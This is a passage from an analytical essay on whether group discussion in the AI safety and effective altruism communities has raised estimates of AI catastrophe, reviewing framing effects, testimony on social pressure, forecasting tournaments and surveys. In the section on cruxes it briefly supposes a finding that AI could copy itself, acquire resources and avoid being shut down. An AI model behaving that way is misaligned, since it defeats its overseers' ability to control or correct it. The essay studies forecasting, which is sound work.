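Doubling the odds turns 1% into about 2% but 50% into about 67%, so the size of a shift depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The choice of scale can even determine whether a group appears to have become more or less alarmed. Suppose two members estimate 1% and 40% before a discussion, and 4% and 30% after it. Their average estimate falls from 20.5% to 17%. But if we average their log-odds and convert the result back into a probability, the average rises from 7.6% to 11.8%.

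Log-odds are usually the better choice, and people may partly think this way already. Madirolas and de Polavieja found that people combine their own estimate with others' using a weighted geometric mean, which works with ratios. With equal weights, someone who says 1% and hears 16% would move to 4%, whereas an ordinary average would give 8.5%. But the finding comes from estimates of quantities and may not hold for probabilities.

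Log-odds also give tiny estimates a lot of influence. Moving from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as a larger shift than moving from 20% to 60%, even if the person was only guessing at the number of zeros. An estimate of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so a researcher has to drop it or replace it with an arbitrary small number.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines forecasts of annual extinction risk made in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Among the nonzero forecasts, the 95th percentile was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th percentile, depending on the category. When forecasts vary this much, an ordinary average mostly reflects the highest ones.

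Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reporting the median. In a group with an odd number of members, the same person is in the middle whether estimates are expressed as percentages or log-odds, so the direction of the shift can't depend on the scale. But the median can stay the same while everyone else's estimate changes, so individual changes are worth reporting too.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

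How a question is asked can change estimates far more than one would expect a discussion to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. They gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause.

The researchers then went back to the same people and gave them eight or ten reference probabilities, such as a person's chance of being killed by lightning. They also asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. The median estimate fell to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

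The AI estimate fell by a factor of about 600,000, which equals halving the odds 19 times. By comparison, a group that goes from 20% to 33% after a discussion has doubled its odds once.

The public's estimate of one in 30 million may be no more considered than the 2% it gave when asked for a percentage. When Karger's team ran a follow-up without the lowest of the reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything on your list". The comparison also can't show how much the reference probabilities and the answer format each contributed, because both changed together.

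At the time of the 2024 interview, the researchers had not tried this on superforecasters or domain experts. People who work with probabilities, or have thought about AI risk for years, would probably change their answers less. Even if they changed them a lot less than the public did, the change could still be larger than most discussions would produce. An expert's estimate falling by a factor of only ten, from 20% to 2%, would be a much bigger change than a group's estimate rising from 20% to 33%.

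Karger doesn't think researchers should give up on small probabilities. He describes an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking about them. Participants estimate how likely someone is to die from causes such as lightning or a falling fridge, and their answers are compared with the real figures to see which wording works best. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers, but they don't establish whether those methods would also work for questions about extinction.

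Despite this instability, researchers may still be able to detect a small shift after a discussion. If people answer the same question in the same format before and after, the wording alone can't explain the change. But the discussion may supply new reference probabilities. A newcomer who used to compare AI with plane crashes and now hears colleagues say 20%, 50% and 90% may start to think of 15% as low. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

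A newcomer's estimate could therefore rise from 2% to 15% while she remains just as optimistic. To distinguish this from a change of belief, researchers could also ask her whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than other events, such as a nuclear war. If her percentage has risen but an AI catastrophe ranks no higher among these events, her beliefs may not have changed much.

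## Why do some people think AI safety discussion has raised estimates of catastrophe?

The suspicion comes largely from people describing what they saw while in or around the community. Most of them were writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and they often discuss AI risk on its online forum. The critics mostly take the risk seriously. They complain about several things, and some, such as hiring only people who agree, would not be group polarization even if they raised the community's estimates.

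### Pressure to agree

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has written that he experienced "what feels like social pressure" to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI. His biggest worry about his views is that they would be very different if he had ended up among different people.

MacAskill thinks the problem comes from trying to find out what's true and change the world at the same time. To someone who expects the world to end soon, a colleague who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful", because the colleague is spreading misinformation. So even sincere people can have a motive to discourage doubt. In the same comment, though, he says he is very worried about the next five to ten years of AI.

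In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he felt his social circle expected him to treat one method of estimating the risk as debunked. The method, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used, is to break a catastrophe down into steps and multiply their probabilities. If there are six steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the answer is 26%. Nate Soares has argued that this method is biased toward low answers. Sempere wanted to give some weight to the possibility that Soares was right and some to the possibility that the low answers were.

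Pressure like this would raise estimates, and the people applying it might not notice, because they would think they were just pointing out a known mistake. Someone who found Soares's argument convincing replied that "debunked" was too strong, and that Sempere was right to resist if his friends were using that word.

Not every sceptic feels strong social pressure to take the arguments for doom seriously. In the forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Matthew Barnett (2020) explains why he is more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists. One reason is that he thinks it will probably be fairly easy to give AI systems acceptable goals. When a fellow sceptic complained of "massive social pressure" to take the arguments for doom seriously, Barnett replied that he hadn't felt it, at least not strongly. He didn't think people had censored or unfairly maligned his views much, though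 he thought they had largely ignored his arguments.

Another user pointed out that Barnett's estimates were probably close to the community's median. If so, his experience may not be good evidence of how people treat someone who thinks AI is about as likely to kill them as lightning. Barnett replied that he disagreed with the community about a lot more than the probability of catastrophe.

This testimony is good evidence that some people feel pressure, but it doesn't show how much the pressure changes their estimates, because none of these people gives estimates from before and after they felt it. People who felt pushed also have a reason to write about it, and the testimony can't include anyone who changed their mind without noticing. MacAskill can't know what he would have believed around different people, and the experiment on Obama and Bush suggests that people underestimate how far a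 discussion has moved them.

### Retreats and university groups

MacAskill was replying to a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, who had written about why he left the movement. Three months after getting involved, the student went to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat where almost everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and went home convinced. Several months later, he decided that he had been "duped".

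He thinks retreats make it hard to disagree. Newcomers don't want to stand out among strangers, and they spend several days hearing confident claims with no time to look up the counterarguments.

The retreat in some ways resembles the experiments in which groups polarized, because nearly everyone there agreed and he doesn't mention anyone arguing the other side. But a newcomer who joins a convinced crowd can come to agree with them through ordinary persuasion or conformity, without the group's own views becoming any more extreme. His story is also about which cause deserves priority, and someone can put AI first while thinking the chance of catastrophe is 3%.

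He also describes a practice that looks more like selection. At the end of an introductory course, he asked the five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the first two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and he didn't follow up with the other three. After a few years, this would fill a group with people who worry about AI, even if nobody had changed their mind.

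He suspects that he overestimates how persuasive the organisers are, and that most of the people who stay already had similar views. He once hosted a retreat for students from four universities, and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously.

Sempere has a similar worry about the San Francisco Bay Area, the centre of the AI industry. He has noticed that people who move there often raise their estimates of AI risk, and he suspects social pressure. He argues that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to all sorts of ideas, true or not. He saw this at a rationality camp for young people, although he doesn't necessarily expect that experience to generalize.

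Moving to the Bay Area could also raise people's estimates for good reasons, because there they can talk to the researchers building the most advanced systems. People who move there for AI safety have often been getting more worried for a while, so their estimates might have kept rising if they had stayed home.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop and popularise the arguments for AI risk, published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". In it he treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded that people should be wary of deferring to his estimate.

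Ben Garfinkel thinks a decent number of people are more frightened than they need to be, partly because they defer too much to Yudkowsky and other prominent figures. Some defer directly, while others do so through what he calls "deference cascades", deferring to someone who was already deferring to someone else. He worries most about newcomers, who may not know how much the experts disagree.

A cascade can make one opinion look like several. If three colleagues say 40% because they all trust the same essay, a newcomer who counts them as three independent judges will be far too confident in that figure. Glaeser and Sunstein use the term "Credulous Bayesians" for people who make this kind of mistake.

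Most of Garfinkel's post is about Yudkowsky's track record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001, he apparently thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

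A poor track record would be a reason not to follow Yudkowsky's estimates, but it wouldn't show that people do follow them. As evidence that they do, Garfinkel points out that "Death with Dignity" caused a big reaction even though it contained no significant new arguments. He concludes that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the reasons he gives for them, much as participants in some experiments shifted their answers after seeing other people's answers without any arguments.

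The big reaction is suggestive, but the essay may have upset people without changing their estimates. Yudkowsky thinks the tone of the discussion changed so quickly once he spoke out because other people had been worried about how their views would be received and were waiting for somebody else to speak first. If he is right, the essay changed what people said more than what they believed.

One AI researcher agreed with Garfinkel that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thought people should defer to Yudkowsky more. The researcher argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky was right about AI risk long before most people. Garfinkel replied that the community already takes AI risk seriously and now needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The researcher also warned that if people only trust cautious colleagues with moderate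 numbers, they may be trusting people who got those numbers by deferring to others. A cascade of deference could therefore lower estimates as well as raise them.

Some people already correct for this. Someone who works at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, explained their estimate of about 5%. They start with a middling to high figure because they find the most worried experts' arguments fairly persuasive, then lower it because of concerns like Sempere's. They also pointed out that if everyone discounts the most worried people's numbers, those people have an incentive to exaggerate. Another forum user doubted that anyone does so in practice.

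### Hiring people who agree

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who wrote about her experience of the effective altruism movement between 2015 and 2020, is more worried about who gets in. Effective altruist organisations often say they want "value-aligned" people. Cremer searched their public documents for a concise definition of the term but found none. Her impression was that it means agreeing on the fundamentals while being free to argue about the details.

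She sees why organisations want this. A team gets more done if nobody has to defend its basic assumptions every week. But it loses the people who would have questioned those assumptions, so its mistakes can go unnoticed.

Cremer says that members of the movement trust each other's judgement more than that of outside experts, and will adjust their estimate of an extreme event's probability if another member makes an extreme prediction about it. One reply to her was that this may be reasonable when the members are the experts, because few people outside the movement have studied the risk of extinction.

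Cremer's clearest figures on how alike effective altruists think concern ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23% in a survey of philosophers. Cremer suggests that effective altruists may agree because they are right, or because something else, such as recruitment, shared reading or groupthink, has made them unusually similar. She acknowledges that there is little data on how alike members think. Agreement about ethics also doesn't imply agreement about the probability of catastrophe.

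Money gives members a reason to keep quiet. Cremer says that others shared her worries but hadn't spoken out for fear of losing respect or funding. She and Luke Kemp later wrote a paper criticising research on existential risk. MacAskill replied that he was pained to hear that people had discouraged its publication and that this had led to worries about the authors' funding. He invited anyone seeking funding for in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas to email him.

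An AI safety researcher who doubts the case for catastrophe could lose their career, whereas no one's salary was at stake in the laboratory experiments. This pressure would mainly distort what researchers say in public, though people who defend a position for years may come to believe it.

### The arguments nobody makes

Sempere also objects that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put as much effort into arguments that it isn't. This imbalance can arise without anyone feeling pressure. Someone who hears about AI risk and thinks the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million will probably work on something else, so the strongest case for scepticism never gets written.

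He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full time than work full time to refute it, so a fair-minded reader might conclude that the apologists have an answer to everything. The forecaster admits that this doesn't show the side with more defenders is wrong, because defenders of evolution have a similar advantage over creationists.

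This is the most convincing of the critics' arguments because it explains how careful people could reach estimates that are too high without anyone behaving badly. The earlier example of five people whose discussion never includes the five counterarguments illustrates the same problem. But one-sided arguments would also mislead someone who read about AI alone. Discussion would spread those arguments, but it wouldn't be the original source of the imbalance.

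A defender of high estimates replied that plenty of people have looked for counterarguments, though less thoroughly, and that the field is old enough that most of the good arguments on both sides should have turned up by now. That is a fair reply about objections someone could think of in an afternoon, but it's less reassuring about those that would take years of full-time work, since hardly anyone has been paid to develop them.

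In *Epistemics Part 1* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, also worries about what gets funded. He says the movement's donors have set up institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and offered $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about AI risk. Donors reward work that appeals to them, so published opinions can drift toward their views even if nobody intends it. Authors who mostly cite each other's blog posts can also create a false sense of consensus.

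Thorstad comes closest to naming group polarization. He asks whether the "biases of self-selecting, homogenous, internet-driven groups" lead the community's deliberations astray, and whether its habit of stating probabilities makes members agree more than they should, but he leaves both questions for later essays. In *Podcast Interview with David Thorstad on Existential Risk*, he argues separately that the probability of existential catastrophe is much lower than many effective altruists believe, which could be true even if discussion has had no effect on anyone's estimate.

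Garfinkel has also pointed out that the community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. A person who first hears of a new threat to human survival might reasonably put its probability at around 10%. If researchers can study the threat properly, they may find that the probability is much lower. Nobody has been able to do this for AI, so the estimate could stay at 10%. That would explain a fairly high estimate even if discussion had no effect, though not one of 80%.

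### Reading lists, votes and rivals

Other habits of the community match the experiments less closely than critics might expect. University groups often take new members through the same readings. If the readings are one-sided, they should influence a newcomer much as a one-sided discussion would. But people who have been in the community for years have all read the same things, so persuasive arguments theory predicts that they will hardly shift.

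The forum also shows a score for each comment, so readers can see what other people approve of but not why. In April 2024, Barnett posted a long summary of his disagreements, which reached a score of 134. Sceptical comments like this should score badly in a community that punishes doubt. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of the summary, thanked him for keeping these views in the discussion. However, one popular comment is little evidence about the doubts that people never post.

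The community also has rivals, including people who want faster AI development, and self-categorization theory suggests that this rivalry could make members' views more extreme. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett reports that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup. He compares such reactions to the behaviour of a cult. The insult shows that some members think in terms of sides, but it was about his job, not his estimate of catastrophe.

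Estimates of catastrophe also vary more than one would expect if the pressure to agree were overwhelming. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, Paul Christiano 46% and Roman Yampolskiy 99.9%. MacAskill says that core researchers are often much more uncertain than "the vibe" suggests, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, were pretty sceptical of existential risk from AI.

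His remark is more reassuring about the researchers than about everyone else. A newcomer who judges her colleagues' views by the mood of the group may think they are more worried than they are, and raise her own estimate to match a consensus that doesn't exist. Publishing the actual distribution of members' estimates might then lower hers.

### Pressure to state lower numbers

A high estimate can be embarrassing outside the AI safety community, so a researcher who wants a government or a university department to listen has a reason to choose a more respectable number. Some of the people most worried about AI complain that their colleagues in policy give in to this pressure. They describe people who can't decide whether the risk is nearer 25% or 90%, and who therefore tell elected officials that they are unsure, but not that they consider the whole situation reckless.

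One forum user suggested that sceptics tone down their views among effective altruists, while believers do so everywhere else. If so, the same person might give different estimates to different audiences without changing their mind.

Even within the community, people at both ends of the range of opinion can feel pressure to moderate their views. The same user compared it to a debate in which most people want a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Someone who wants no minimum wage and someone who wants $40 will both feel this pressure.

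Social pressure on people at both extremes can even lower a group's average estimate. Suppose five people privately put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, for an average of about 30%. The two at the extremes feel out of place, so the one at 2% starts saying 5% and the one at 90% starts saying 50%. The average stated estimate is then 23%. The person who began at 2% could truthfully report pressure to give a higher estimate, even though the group's average fell.

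## What happened to AI risk estimates when people discussed them under observation?

In three studies, people estimated AI risk, encountered arguments about it, and then estimated it again. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of them, a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller project in 2023. The third is the survey of the Harvard book talk in March 2026.

| Study | Group | Before | After | Change in odds |
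|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | 6% | 3% | Down by half |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | Down 24% |
| 2023 project | Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | Down 25% |
| 2023 project | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | Up 20% |
| Harvard talk | Audience | 50.5% | 56.9% | Up 29% |

The changes in the estimates are easier to compare than the estimates themselves, because the Harvard figures are means, the others are medians, and the questions differed. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, the 2023 project about extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the Harvard survey about extinction or permanent disempowerment with no date.

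Three of the five rows show a fall, though all five should show a rise if talking about AI risk simply made people more alarmed. But the critics' complaint is about discussion among people who already agree, and participants in the tournament and the 2023 project spent much of their time with people who disagreed with them.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on a particular danger such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. They estimated the chance that each danger would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some shorter-run questions. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier work had used "AI risk" for outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

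Ezra Karger described the procedure to 80,000 Hours. Participants first gave their forecasts privately. The organisers then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to work together. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, in more than five million words altogether.

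Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes for being persuasive. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions about 2100, a bonus for being right wouldn't motivate anyone, so they rewarded people for correctly guessing what superforecasters and other experts would say.

This order of events is nearly ideal for studying group polarization. If the experts became more worried while talking among themselves and less worried after meeting the superforecasters, that would look like polarization followed by depolarization. But the 6% and 3% in the table come from the first and last stages, so a group that rose from 6% to 9% among fellow experts and then fell to 3% would look the same as one that fell steadily. The medians from the end of the stage with separate teams bear most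 directly on the critics' suspicion.

Even those medians would be an imperfect test, because the experts on a team weren't necessarily like-minded. The organisers mixed experts from different fields, so an AI researcher might have shared a team with a climate scientist and a nuclear weapons specialist, neither of whom had thought much about AI. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The expert teams therefore probably included many people from the community critics have in mind, along with many outsiders.

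The superforecasters' teams were probably more like-minded on AI, since most of their members thought extinction very unlikely. Polarization would therefore lower their estimates.

### Both medians fell

The gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' median shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds, because the superforecasters' median fell too. The experts' odds were about 13 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. Karger himself says that anyone who cares about ratios won't see much convergence.

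The superforecasters' estimate fell, although it should have risen toward the experts' if the two groups were persuading each other. Polarization within the superforecasters' own teams could explain the fall. A group that starts at 0.5% should go down whether "more extreme" means further from 50% or further from outsiders' estimates. But the change was small, from 0.5% to about 0.38%, and other minor influences could also have caused it.

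The experts lowered their estimates, which doesn't fit the critics' suspicion well. If polarization had moved the experts away from the superforecasters, their estimates should have risen. Polarization away from 50% could explain the fall, but so could ordinary persuasion by the superforecasters.

The results also show no sign of the rhetorical asymmetry that Sunstein and his colleagues proposed for juries. If frightening stories about AI had a built-in advantage in discussion, both medians should have risen.

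### What else could have lowered the estimates?

Karger suggests that news of the growing attention to AI safety may have made the experts less worried. Superforecasters read the news too, so this could explain why both medians fell. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its results can't show how either group reacted to it.

Dropout is a more serious problem because it can change a group's median estimate without anyone changing their mind. According to a commenter on the announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Suppose five experts privately put the risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3%, halving as the AI experts' estimate did.

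Karger points out that the most worried experts may prefer to spend their time reducing the risk instead of forecasting it. He was explaining who might have declined to sign up, but this is also a plausible reason for them to quit.

Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He worries less about the final estimates, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and he thinks those who left wouldn't have either. The AI experts' median could have halved, even with so few people changing their minds, because a few people near the middle changed their answers or because the group's membership changed.

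The narrowing of the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.05) if the forecasts are treated as independent, but they weren't, because people on the same team had spent months reading each other's arguments. Karger is right not to put much weight on the result.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participation was uneven, and the quality of the debate varied a lot. Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In the best ones, people changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Karger compares the worst to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

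In one kind of exchange, an expert based a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were just "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. Neither side made any progress. The objection was still useful, because an expert who borrows Ord's number adds no independent evidence for it. On a team where everyone trusted Ord, nobody might have raised this objection.

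Participants who commented on the announcement complained about the format, which was entirely written and online. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. This is only a guess, but it would fit self-categorization theory.

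Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. As support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

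Karger raised the possibility of a more innocent explanation for that pattern in his interview. Someone who expects AI progress to be exponential and someone who expects it to be flat may agree about the next two years but disagree completely about 2100. It is also unclear which group should have changed its estimates, since the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on the short-run questions it could score.

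The paper's most relevant finding for group polarization is that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Spending time with worried colleagues may make worry seem more common than it is. But people often assume that others think as they do, which could explain the mistake on its own.

If social comparison affects these estimates at all, seeing the other teams' forecasts should have lowered them. This might have contributed to the fall in the experts' median, but the finding concerns the strongest proponents, who weren't necessarily near that median.

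The participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Part of the task was to guess what superforecasters would say, which is easier for a superforecaster with typical views. Their success therefore doesn't show that they were better informed or that their lower estimates are more accurate.

### Eleven concerned people and eleven sceptics

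Some people thought participants had failed to persuade each other because they had to discuss pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. So in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" on AI alone, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. People in the effective altruism community recommended them, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They are therefore closer than the tournament's experts to the people critics are talking about.

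Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls, sometimes with outside experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians, measured in log-odds, shrank by about 8%. Vinokur and Burnstein's divided groups of undergraduates converged much more, but few of these 22 people can have been new to the arguments about AI.

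The small movement was not all due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. From their numbers alone, it would have looked as if the sceptics had persuaded them. The sceptics' tiny rise could be regression to the mean, because the organisers had chosen them for their very low answers. There was no control group to test this.

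Both sides in the project could summarise each other's arguments well, so the concerned participants had understood the sceptics' case. If their estimates had been high mainly because the counterarguments were missing from their argument pool, eight weeks with 11 sceptics should have lowered them a lot.

The strongest counterarguments may still have been missing. Sempere complains that hardly anyone has spent years developing them, and that a superforecaster can't make up for that in 80 hours. The concerned participants may also have examined the sceptics' arguments more closely than their own. But for these 11 people, simple ignorance of the other side doesn't look like the main explanation.

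### What they disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that AI would become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen then, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

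The sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing one of a broad set of very bad outcomes, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The concerned group said 40%. Several of the sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high, although their estimates for 2100 alone might suggest that they found the idea silly.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans had often wiped out less intelligent species after arriving in a new place, including large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Years of discussion in a like-minded community could strengthen either way of thinking, or people could join communities that already shared theirs. The project's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

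Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. Conversations about AI alone wouldn't obviously explain this pattern. However, effective altruists also discuss pandemics and nuclear war, and someone might expect AI to make both risks worse.

### Would they change their minds if their friends did?

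The organisers also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't happen. On average, the organisers expected that learning whether it happened would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' estimates by about 1.2 percentage points.

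Another highly informative crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their estimates. This is probably these studies' most direct evidence that estimates of AI risk depend on other people's estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that if people whose judgement you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably learned something. Social pressure is the alternative explanation, and the project couldn't separate the two. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people aren't very good at.

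Even sensibly adjusting an estimate in response to other people's can go wrong in a close-knit group. Suppose one researcher reads a worrying paper and raises her estimate from 20% to 30%. Her colleagues notice and raise theirs, assuming she knows something. She then sees that they have become more worried and goes up to 40%. Each step seems reasonable to the person taking it, but the group has counted one paper several times.

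### The Harvard talk

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Few of the roughly 180 people there could have spoken, so the event was more persuasion than group discussion.

Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so the speaker was measuring the effect of his own talk. The polls were anonymous and used the same questions both times, which leaves less room for bias. But the researchers could match answers for only 89 people, about half the audience, and the lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the authorship.

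After the event, 29 of the 89 chose a higher range of probabilities, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer. People who knew less about the subject moved more. (The counts in the table follow from the paper's percentages.)

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Up | Down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
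| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before, and moved up.

Persuasive arguments theory predicts this pattern, since an argument is new to people only the first time they hear it. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, so it is too small to mean much. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been readier to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. It's also possible that the experts had already heard all the arguments and two of them were reconsidering their views.

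Participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, which could have exaggerated the pattern. Someone who has just heard many surprising arguments may decide that they knew little beforehand, while someone who was unimpressed may feel that they already knew it all.

Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the arguments didn't give reliably higher estimates than people who had heard little. If years of exposure steadily raised estimates, one would expect a difference. However, everyone there had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who attend such an event are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could have hidden a real difference.

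The audience's opinions on policy come closest to the classic polarization result. Before the event, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they were a like-minded group. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. As in the early experiments, people moved further in the direction they already leaned, but here a persuasive speaker probably influenced them, rather than the other participants.

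People also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, not just becoming more uncertain. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the arguments convinced them, since sitting in a room with people who seem to agree can have the same effect.

An AI safety course or fellowship would fit the critics' descriptions better than a public lecture does. Newcomers spend weeks reading the same material and discussing it in small groups, often with an organiser who is already worried. If the Harvard pattern holds, their estimates should rise most early on and then level off. Data to test this would have to include the people who quit and those the organisers never followed up.

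## Can surveys separate discussion from recruitment and new evidence?

Surveys mostly can't separate the effect of discussion from those of recruitment and new evidence. People who work on AI safety give higher catastrophe estimates than other AI researchers, but surveys don't establish that the safety community's estimates have risen, because researchers have rarely asked its members the same question twice. Any rise could be due to who joined the community or how fast AI improved, with discussion adding little.

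### Have the community's estimates risen?

At least three surveys have asked people who work on existential risk for an overall estimate. The table lists them alongside two rounds of the large survey of AI researchers.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers (56% of those invited) | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
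| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk (about 38%) | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| 2022 | 149 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers (15% response to the whole survey) | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
| February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

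*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes the 2020 survey, but that survey's overall estimates appear in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports the 2021 survey.

Taken at face value, the community's median estimate tripled in nine months and then fell slightly over the next five years. The people who ran the first two surveys looked instead for methodological explanations for the increase, partly because the 2020 survey got lower answers even though its question also counted deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised them.

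One possible explanation for the higher mean in 2021 is a change in who replied. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer that year worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Nate Soares leads, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Those five gave a mean estimate of 80%, but removing them lowers the 2021 mean only from 40% to about 35%, so they can't be the main reason for the increase.

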